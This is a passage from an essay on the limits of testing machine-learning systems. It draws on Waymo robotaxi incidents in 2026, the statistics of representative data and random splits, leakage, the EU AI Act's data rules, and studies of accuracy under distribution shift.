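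The disruption was still serious. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

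These cars had encountered dark traffic signals before, but not so many at once, and the damage came from the queue for human help. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the operators can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, so hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises the rate to 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. Engineers who tested one car at a time at a dark signal would never see this, however often they repeated the test, because an operator would answer every request promptly.

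For a single car, the blackout was a covariate shift, in which a rare input became common and the right response stayed the same. If the system is the whole fleet and its remote agents, the input is the state of an entire district, and Waymo seems to have had no experience of a district in this state. There was probably some performative change as well, since the waiting cars added to the congestion.

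It is open to question how far the case supports premise 3, that an open environment produces inputs from outside the tested distribution. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" in handling the surge, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. He has a good case because large blackouts have happened before, simple multiplication shows the effect on the queue, and Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge.

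So the power cut only weakly supports the claim that some inputs are impossible to foresee, and is much better evidence that a list of single conditions leaves out their combinations. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, a parade or a dark signal, combine in more than a billion ways, which is too many to test.

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes should help in the next blackout, but San Francisco's next big surprise was a different problem. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July, holiday gridlock lasted so long that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for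 hours.

### Can developers close the environment?

Operators can keep a learned system out of open environments. A shuttle can follow one fixed route, a robotaxi can stay inside a geofence (a boundary drawn on its map), and a warehouse can admit only robots and standard pallets. The system then only has to recognise familiar conditions and stop in all others, so a single response covers every surprise. If this works, premise 3 may be true of the world at large but make no difference to a well-confined system.

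The plan depends on noticing when conditions have ceased to be familiar. For some boundaries this is easy. Satellite positioning can tell a car whether it is on a freeway, and a clock can tell it whether it is night. Other boundaries, such as the edge of a fog bank, take the same fallible sensing as driving itself. The risk per trip from leaving the domain is roughly

P(leaving) × P(not noticing, having left) × P(harm, having not noticed).

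Suppose one trip in 1,000 leaves the domain, the car fails to detect this in 5 percent of those cases, and half of those failures cause harm. Then one trip in 40,000 is harmful. Waymo reports tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California, so a fleet making that many trips could have a harmful one about every day. The 5 percent figure is the hardest to trust, because developers can measure it only for departures they have examples of.

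Waymo has had this difficulty with roadworks. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving and in June decided on a recall, which for these cars means a software change. The remedy included software to detect when a car is already inside a construction zone.

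Even so, eleven more cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its operating conditions to keep the cars away from such closures. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents and attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances. Roadworks are a familiar kind of input, yet the episode shows how difficult it can be to keep a car out of a place that everyone agrees is off limits.

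A system can also notice the boundary and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes Waymo cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a fast road and then slow down without stopping. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

Stopping can be the wrong response too. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that engineers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when they are unsure. In a warehouse, this causes a delay of a few minutes, but cars that stopped at a junction during a blackout held up an ambulance and fire crews. On a public road, "anything else" therefore can't be a single entry with a single response, because the safe response depends on what the vehicle has encountered.

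People can sometimes recognise better than the system when conditions are moving beyond what it can handle. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that in November 2026 Waymo suspended its entire San Francisco service ahead of further storms, after several of its cars had got stuck on flooded streets. Suspending the service removed the need to rely on the cars to estimate the depth of the water. This approach works for hazards that can be forecast, but it leaves the city without Waymo's taxis while the storms last.

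The objection succeeds where a physical barrier encloses the system, the owner controls what enters, and stopping is harmless. In some factory cells, for example, opening the gate cuts the robot's power. The switch on the gate doesn't have to recognise a person or anything else. A damaged part may still cause the robot to make an error, but the fence limits the harm to what is inside. For such systems, premise 3 is false or makes little difference to safety, and much of industrial automation works this way.

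Fixed routes and geofences achieve less. Developers can map and test every building, junction and permanent sign a vehicle will meet, but they can't know in advance who will step into the road, what the weather will be, or what other people will be driving. Premise 3 therefore still holds for these systems, although there are fewer surprises than on an unrestricted road. In other settings, the choice of domain helps even less. A hospital can decide not to use a model on children if the model's data came from adults, but it can't turn away patients because they have a disease that nobody has described yet.

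## Representative data, and why validation data share the gaps of training data

A hospital can't choose its patients and a taxi company can't choose the weather, so developers of machine-learning systems for them usually offer a different assurance, that the data are representative. If the data were representative in every respect that matters, premise 4 would be harmless, because any gaps that validation data shared with training data would be unimportant. Whether the assurance is useful depends on what the developers mean by "representative".

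### Three meanings that come apart

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on the term in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, apply their classification to machine learning. Sometimes "representative" is only praise. Sometimes it means typical, or refers to a sampling method that the writer describes later. The remaining uses matter more for judging a model:

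- A miniature has the same proportions as the population. If 30 percent of patients are over seventy, so are 30 percent of the sample.
- Coverage means that every relevant kind of case is present, in whatever proportion.
- Absence of selection means that nothing in the way people gathered the data favoured some cases over others, as when they draw names by lot.

If a health service picks 1,000 of its million patients at random, every patient is equally likely to be chosen, but the sample can still lack coverage. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain disease, there is about a 90 percent chance that the sample includes nobody with it. An archive with 100 scans of each of ten diseases covers all ten, but it doesn't reflect the mix of patients a clinic sees. A company could recruit volunteers through an app until their ages and sexes matched the census, but this method would still favour people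 who own a phone and like answering questions.

Early survey statisticians faced this last problem. *A prediction approach to representative sampling* (Thomsen and Zhang, 2023) recounts how Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, presented a partial survey to his international colleagues in Bern in 1895. He had picked men from the 1890 census by district, by age (17, 22, 27 and so on) and by the first letter of their names. To show that the sample was representative, he compared its tables with those of the full census.

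Such a comparison can only cover what the census recorded. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman proposed calling the sampling method, rather than the sample, representative if it lets a statistician calculate an interval that contains the true value with a chosen frequency, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". In practice, this requires random selection with known probabilities. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only a random sample lets anyone reason from the variables they can check to the ones they can't.

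*Sample representation in the social sciences* instead defends the older idea that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features. That is reasonable where researchers know which features are relevant, as they may for voting or wages, but nobody knows all the relevant features for a vision system.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) holds that no one can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. This seems too strong as a general claim, since Neyman designed his sampling method for unknown populations. But it is right about most machine-learning data, because Neyman's method requires giving every member of the population a known chance of selection, and no one can do that for the pictures a car's camera will take next year.

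People who publish datasets mostly aim for coverage, meaning varied examples, rather than a miniature that keeps the population's proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 32 from the computer-vision conference ICCV. They found coverage in 61 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 84 percent of the ICCV papers, and the miniature in 14 and 31 percent. About 9 and 6 percent claimed representativeness without giving a reason. Collecting data for variety conflicts with the theory of test scores, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and so assumes random draws from the distribution of interest. If a varied set of street scenes shows as many tricycles as cars, it may yield a precise error rate, but only for streets with that mix.

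The two aims can also conflict in training. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard predicted the incomes of Californians from census survey data. A representative sample, which mirrored the state by age, sex and race, produced almost the same squared error as a training set five times its size (0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample of equal size that favoured unusual people had a higher overall error, 0.8321, but it reduced two measures of disparity between white and Native American people by about 30 and 40 percent compared with the representative sample. Native Americans made up 0.9 percent of the data, so the representative sample of 31,306 people would have included only about 280.

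Here, data are representative if they match a named target population in the respects that matter for a named use. Without a named population and use, no one can check whether a dataset is representative.

### How a random split copies the selection

A test set represents only the dataset it was drawn from, as Chasalow and Levy point out, though many developers would call theirs representative because they drew it at random.

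To see why, let s = 1 for cases that entered the collection and s = 0 for the others in the target population. The collected examples have the distribution

P(x, y | s = 1) = P(x, y) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1).

The term P(s = 1 | x, y) is the chance that a case of a given kind got in. It might be high for patients of a teaching hospital and zero for people who never see a doctor. When the developers then split the collection at random, they ignore x and y, so both parts keep this same distribution. The test score therefore estimates E[error | s = 1], the error in the selected population. The error in the target population is

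E[error] = P(s = 1) × E[error | s = 1] + P(s = 0) × E[error | s = 0].

Every test example has s = 1, so the test contains no information about E[error | s = 0], the expected error on the missing cases, unless the developers assume something about how those cases resemble the others.

Chance can make the training and test sets differ slightly. If the collection contains a single photograph of snow, it will end up in only one of them. But one photograph in a test set of 10,000 can change the measured error by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

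Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The best-known example is the magazine Literary Digest's poll before the US presidential election of 1936. The magazine posted mock ballots to ten million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Poorer Americans often had neither a telephone nor a car. About 2.4 million people replied. For a random sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. The magazine underestimated Franklin Roosevelt's share of the vote by about 19 points and predicted that he would lose an election he won in a landslide. The pollster George Gallup, who was promoting his own much smaller surveys, blamed the magazine's faith in sample size.

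### The numbers for a model

Suppose 95 percent of the images in a driving dataset show dry roads and the other 5 percent show heavy rain. If a pedestrian detector errs on 2 percent of the dry images and 30 percent of the rainy ones, its overall error rate on the dataset is 3.4 percent (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%). In a place where it rains heavily half the time, the same detector would err on 16 percent of images.

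The normal approximation gives the 3.4 percent a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 test images and about 0.04 points with a million. The additional images make the developers more certain of 3.4 percent, but that figure is still wrong for the rainy place.

If they recorded the weather, they can reweight the results, but they lose precision. Only 500 of the 10,000 images show rain, so they know the error rate in rain to within about 4 points, and the corrected figure of 16 percent to within about 2. With 5,000 images of each condition, the margin on the corrected figure would be about 0.7 points. A test set with good coverage can therefore be more useful than a miniature, as long as someone records the conditions and later finds out the right weights. Neyman's theory allows this, since it doesn't require every member of the population to have the same chance of selection.

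Now add snow (condition C), which is absent from the data and makes up 10 percent of the driving in use. If dry roads and rain share the other 90 percent in their old proportions, the overall error is

0.9 × 3.4% + 0.1 × e = 3.06% + 0.1 × e,

where e is the error in snow. Since e can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the overall error lies between about 3.1 and 13.1 percent, and no analysis of the test results can narrow that range. The developers could assume that snow is no harder than rain, which would lower the upper limit to about 6.1 percent. But their evidence for this would have to come from somewhere else, such as physics or experience with other detectors.

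The width of the range, ten percentage points, equals the share of snow, which the developers may not know either. If that share were 30 percent, the error could be anywhere from 2.4 to 32.4 percent.

### Where the shared gaps come from

Some gaps arise before anyone collects data. A sampling frame is the list or source from which statisticians draw a sample. *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) describes the gap between the frame and the population, using the example of a survey of office typewriters that leaves out small firms. It adds that judging whether a frame is good enough takes knowledge of the subject, and that statistical theory can't decide the matter.

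Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an investigation of the patient groups that researchers had used to train American clinical models. Of the studies it analysed, 71 percent used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. The models may work well in those 34 states, but their test scores aren't evidence of it, because the test patients came from the same few places as the training patients.

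A dataset also contains nothing from after its collection ended. Researchers have used the UCI Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 US survey, in hundreds of papers. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which bought over twice as much in 1994 as it does now. However researchers split the records, the training and validation data both describe people in 1994.

Chasalow and Levy describe a much older case of the same fault. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two thirds of the standard benefit. They justified this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources, and claimed that the difference in death rates would always exist. Activists replied that emancipation had broken the connection between past and future death rates, and that equal treatment was a right in any case. If the insurers had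 checked one random half of the 1870 figures against the other, the two would have matched almost perfectly, but the match would have had no bearing on either objection.

Labels are a subtler problem, because the same people, following the same instructions, usually label both the training and the validation data. The National Academies mention annotators who forget to draw a box around an object, put it in the wrong place or give it the wrong name. If such mistakes are random, they mostly make a good model look worse than it is. Systematic mistakes can make a bad model look better than it is. Suppose 4 percent of the photographs in a collection show coyotes, and the annotators labelled them all as dogs. A model that learns to call coyotes dogs makes no measured errors on these photographs, while one that recognises coyotes is marked wrong on all of them.

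For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets and had people check many of them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. On the mislabelled images, larger models tended to beat smaller ones when scored against the original labels and to lose to them when scored against the corrected ones. This suggests that the larger models had learned some of the annotators' mistakes and scored higher for repeating them. The datasets are old, but any project that uses the same annotators for its training and test data runs the same risk.

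A random split also hides shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the development data but not in the setting of use. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear, though they cite no study. Suppose 95 percent of the bear photographs and 5 percent of the dog photographs show snow. A program that looks only for snow will score 95 percent on both the training set and the test set, but it will call every bear a dog where there is no snow.

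Engineers can look for shortcuts by replacing the backgrounds of test images, or with tools that show which part of an image determined the answer. According to the National Academies, developers can also arrange the training data to break a misleading correlation that they anticipate. For example, a developer who suspects that a model relies on snow in the background can add photographs of dogs in snow. A correlation that nobody has thought of, such as a faint mark left by one brand of camera, is harder to break.

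The last fault, leakage, occurs when information from the test set gets into training. It makes the test too easy, on top of the effect of any gaps in the data. If a hospital has five X-rays of each patient and its developers split them at random by image, most patients will appear in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well by recognising patients it has seen. Near-identical copies have the same effect. If a fifth of the test examples have copies in the training set and the model gets all of these right, the measured error rate will be 4 percent when the true rate on new examples is 5 percent. Language models have the same problem when benchmark questions appear in their training text.

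In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods do. In one of these studies, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than the older methods.

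Careful handling of the existing data can fix leakage, but not the other faults. The hospital can split its X-rays by patient and remove duplicates. It can also learn a little more from its collection by holding back the most recent year or one entire clinic from training. Testing on the held-back X-rays shows how well the model performs when the time or place changes, at least for changes about as large as those within the collection.

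### Data from a separate team

A more thorough remedy is to collect validation data separately from training data. Kuwajima and colleagues want the mix of test conditions stated in advance, and that mix could guide the separate collection. The National Academies recommend a separate verification and validation team that writes its own data requirements and manages its data with its own staff.

This closes many of the gaps. A second team might photograph bears in a zoo in July, which would expose the reliance on snow, or collect scans in some of the 34 missing states. New annotators might notice the coyotes. And a model can't have memorised patients whom the second team recruited after training ended. Models have often scored lower when researchers tested them on newly collected data, which suggests that the extra work can be worthwhile.

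The benefit depends on how independent the second team is. If both teams use a labelling manual that classes coyotes as dogs, the new annotators will repeat the old mistake. If both use the same camera model, any mark it leaves will appear in both sets of photographs. The second team's data are also selected, but by a different process, so its test score measures the error in a different population, which may not be any closer to the deployment distribution.

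A second team may also miss what the first one forgot. A catalogue of hazards can help, such as CV-HAZOP, which Kuwajima and colleagues mention. It lists things that can go wrong in computer vision and had 1,469 manually registered entries as of their 2019 paper. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid.

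Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 100 conditions matter for a system and each of two teams lists 80 of them. If the teams overlook conditions independently, about 64 will appear on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap then estimates the total, which is how ecologists count fish in a lake:

80 × 80 / 64 = 100.

The two lists together contain 96 conditions, so the teams can tell that about four are missing. But suppose that nobody in the field has thought of 15 of the 100 conditions. Each team lists 80 of the other 85, with about 75 in common, and the same formula gives an estimated total of 80 × 80 / 75, or about 85. The combined lists also contain 85 conditions. The lists overlap more than before, and the teams would conclude that nothing is missing even though 15 conditions are missing.

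Unselected data have an advantage over any catalogue because they can include things that nobody would have put on a list. A company that records every kilometre its test cars drive will capture such things roughly as often as they occur, but it will miss what is too rare to turn up during the recording and what doesn't exist yet.

The National Academies describe the same limit for novelty detectors, components meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. Engineers test these detectors on unusual inputs kept out of training. The measured error rate is valid only if these known novelties are a representative sample of future ones, and the National Academies state that nobody can test this assumption before deployment. They also call the idea of collecting novel inputs "paradoxical", because developers who have such inputs will usually want to train on them, after which the inputs are no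 longer novel.

Premise 4 therefore needs rewording. It is true by construction when the validation data come from a random split, apart from small chance differences. When a separate team gathers the validation data, the premise is often false of particular gaps, and a company that pays for such a team has much better evidence than one that doesn't. The argument against guarantees needs only a weaker premise, which still holds: some kinds of input will be missing from all the data anyone gathers before release, and nobody can tell from those data how many such kinds there are or how often they will occur.

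### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require representative data for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. In the Act, "validation data" means data for tuning, and "testing data" means data for an independent evaluation before release.

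The article ties the data to an intended purpose, so a company has to name a target. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Companies have to document where the data came from, examine them for possible biases, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. A regulator could reasonably object if the data for a Europe-wide recruitment tool came only from applications from two cities.

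The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and it doesn't specify whether the data should be a miniature of the population or have good coverage of it, two aims that can conflict. It allows developers to take the validation set from the training data, and it doesn't require a separate team to gather the testing data. A random split of one well-documented collection might therefore comply, even though such a split can hide faults that all its parts share. No law could require data on a kind of input that doesn't exist yet, so the Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release.

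The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation. Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

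## What happened when models met newly collected data

Premise 2 holds that a test score is evidence only about the distribution that supplied the test examples. Taken strictly, this means that a classifier that gets 95 percent right on its own test set might get 94 percent right on another collection of photographs, or 40 percent. Several teams have tried to find out how much scores usually change by gathering new data and running finished models on them. The National Academies want a separate validation team to do much the same for a single product.

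### Two test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images as similar as they could to those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had been competing for almost ten years. They returned to the sources of the original pictures, an archive of tiny images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and repeated the documented steps. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed a given kind of object, following the original instructions. Students had labelled the original CIFAR-10 images, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

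Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, a loss about eight times the 1.4-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet tests.

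Many people had suspected that years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the old scores. In that case the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10 the team could summarise the results with the formula

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

in percent, so a point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one. For a network with an old score of 93.5 the formula gives 85.3, and the network scored 85.2. Recht and colleagues grant that tuning might have cost every model the same few points, which this comparison couldn't reveal.

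That leaves some difference between the old images and the new ones. The team found a likely source in how the images were chosen, a detail that a description of the dataset would normally leave out. Each candidate image had a selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who had picked it as an example of its class. The team built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when selection frequencies matched those of the original images. It fell by 3.2 points when the set included only images that at least 70 percent of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 points with the most frequently picked images. The 14-point gap between the extremes is about as large as the accuracy range across all the later convolutional networks in the study.

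Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a flaw in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Each picture's frequency came from only a handful of workers, so some pictures got high figures by luck and were harder to recognise than those figures suggested. After the team corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. The models were therefore probably less fragile than they had seemed in 2019, and the new pictures harder. But experts had designed the matching procedure with great care, and it still took a second research team to find the flaw. A company that checks whether its validation data match its customers' data is unlikely to do better.

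### Accuracy on the line

Why would the ranking survive when the scores do not? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Let Φ be the bell-curve function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) about 84 percent and Φ(2) about 98 percent. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and suppose the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the classifier's accuracy is

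Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ puts accuracy on the probit scale, where it is a linear function of s. So if we plot accuracy on one test set against accuracy on another, both on this scale, all the classifiers fall on a line.

In the simplest case, every image in a set is equally hard, so v = 0. Raising the difficulty from 0 to 0.5 then lowers the accuracy of a classifier with skill 2 from 97.7 to 93.3 percent, and that of a classifier with skill 1 from 84.1 to 69.1 percent. These drops of about 4 and 15 points are roughly what happened to better and weaker classifiers on CIFAR-10. This calculation assumes that a single number can describe how good a classifier is on every kind of image.

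Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines under bigger changes in the data, some of them from real applications. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods that predate deep learning to vision transformers, and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They measured the fit of each line with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

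| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later rebuild of its test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 for pre-trained models, 0.536 for others |
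| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random pixel noise | 0.44 |
| Tumour tissue from several hospitals | Tissue from another hospital | No precise trend |

In the rows with a close fit, training a model for longer, on more of the same data or with other hyperparameters moved it along the line and hardly ever off it. This is the best evidence there is that scores on familiar data predict scores on shifted data. The older theory had led nobody to expect it. That theory bounds the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions D and D′ by a measure of how far apart the distributions are:

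|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′).

When d is large, the bound allows two models with equal scores on familiar data to score very differently on D′, but in most of these experiments such models scored about the same on D′.

A buyer who has to choose between two satellite-image classifiers can therefore take the one with the higher familiar score with some confidence. Estimating how accurate it will be next year is another matter. The line's slope and height differ from one shift to the next, and fitting them takes labelled examples from the new setting, with which the buyer could simply test the classifier. (There are ways to estimate accuracy without labels, but they need assumptions of their own.)

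Miller and colleagues also proved when a line must appear in one artificial case, and the proof helps to show where to expect trouble. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and then pushes them some way in a random direction. For any linear classifier that knows nothing about that direction,

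Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

and the typical error of this approximation shrinks like 1/√d. In a space with very many dimensions, a random push is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever the classifier relies on, so it does little damage that the formula doesn't already count. If an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction, the relation can break down completely. It can also break down when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. The team checked this on the pixel noise, which spreads equally in all directions, whereas the variation in real photographs does not. When they gave the noise the same shape as the variation in the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

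Models pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better on both familiar and shifted data. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, their results fell on the same line as those of models without pre-training, but on the wildlife pictures they formed a new line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet contains more camera angles than the wildlife training set, while satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. Models that had never been fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between its old and new test sets than the line predicts, as one would expect if training on a dataset teaches a model some of that dataset's peculiarities.

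### When a better score predicts a worse one

Suppose one classifier looks only at an animal's shape and gets 90 percent of photographs right anywhere. A second also uses the snow in the background, and gets 96 percent right on the test set but 60 percent on photographs where snow is no guide to the animal. The test set ranks the second classifier higher, even though the first is more accurate on those photographs. If the linear relationship between accuracy on the test set and accuracy on new data held everywhere, such cases would be rare in practice.

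Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such inverse correlations in data that other researchers were already using. Their main example is Camelyon17, the tumour tissue dataset in the last row of the table. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within almost every one of the ten groups, further training slowly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new hospital. They then trained thousands more last layers with a method that pushes each one to rely on different features, and the inverse pattern became obvious. Without that method, they found the same pattern to varying extents in four of five other datasets.

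Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed the downward slopes. Those studies compared fully trained models of many architectures, and different architectures tend to learn much the same things. When Teney and colleagues kept only their own fully trained models and put all ten groups in one plot, the slopes disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, because the models had similar scores on familiar data but very different scores on shifted data.

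Developers usually choose among models, and decide when to stop training, by the score on a tuning set from the training distribution. When accuracy on familiar data is negatively correlated with accuracy elsewhere, this practice will reliably pass over the models that would do best elsewhere. How much this matters varies. On the tumour data, the ordinarily trained models covered only a narrow range of familiar scores, so the trade-off was harder to see among these models, which are the kind a developer would actually produce, than among the deliberately diverse ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* adds that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and most large datasets contain both.

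The datasets are also open to question. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift, following the OoDBench+ benchmark. In a diversity shift, new inputs come from a part of the input space that training never covered, but the process that generates the data is the same. In a correlation shift, a shortcut that worked in training weakens or reverses. The satellite images seem to show mainly a diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the satellite test images are several years newer than the training images, but that nobody arranged for a misleading correlation to reverse.

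Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this into a general criticism. They derive conditions under which a shift will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audit the leading datasets and find that most still show accuracy on the line. They argue that these datasets therefore cannot test whether a model resists shortcuts, although many researchers use them for that purpose. This would also explain why training methods designed to withstand shifts have rarely beaten ordinary training on such benchmarks.

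Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung X-rays in which many of the images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will score well on this set but miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the only ones it could help.

The criticism is right about what the benchmarks can test, but it doesn't show that the line is an illusion. If a benchmark counts as well made only when the line is absent, then the line's absence from well-made benchmarks follows from the definition and is not evidence about the world. Whether a user should expect a reversed shortcut depends on how often real deployments contain one, which the audit doesn't measure. Last year's satellite images differ from next year's mainly in their date. A chest X-ray model that moves from patients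 with a diagnosis to patients without one is in a much worse position, and there is no agreed standard for judging such cases yet. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that benchmarks with built-in shortcuts often disagree about which training methods work best.

Models that do better on familiar data can also do better on a new dataset overall, yet do worse on most of the cases in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over the whole test set, the models that did better on familiar images also did better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. The team then searched for a subset of the new images on which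 the reverse was true. They found one with 55,000 images, about 77 percent of the set, on which the correlation was −0.60.

A model can do worse than another on three quarters of the images and still do better overall if it gains enough on the rest. Suppose model A gets 80 percent right on the large group, which makes up 77 percent of the images, and 60 percent right on the rest, while model B gets 79 and 70 percent. Overall, B gets about 76.9 percent right and A gets 75.4.

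A search through 71,433 images might find a subset with almost any property, so the team judged each subset with models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so the search had not just collected hard or mislabelled pictures. On a dataset of photographs, cartoons and sketches, the search found a reversal for only 6 percent of the images, so the method doesn't succeed everywhere. The subsets also made some medical sense. The models that improved overall got worse on patients with diseases of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" a product of averaging over mixed cases. In the published abstract they claim only that it can be, which fits the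 evidence better.

A hospital that picks the model with the best average may therefore pick one of the worse ones for its lung patients. It could find this out by scoring the models separately for each diagnosis, if it already has the diagnoses and thinks to do so.

### Same recipe, same score, different behaviour

The failures described so far came from data that rewarded the wrong features. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that collecting data in which the right features predict well enough is not sufficient to prevent such failures.

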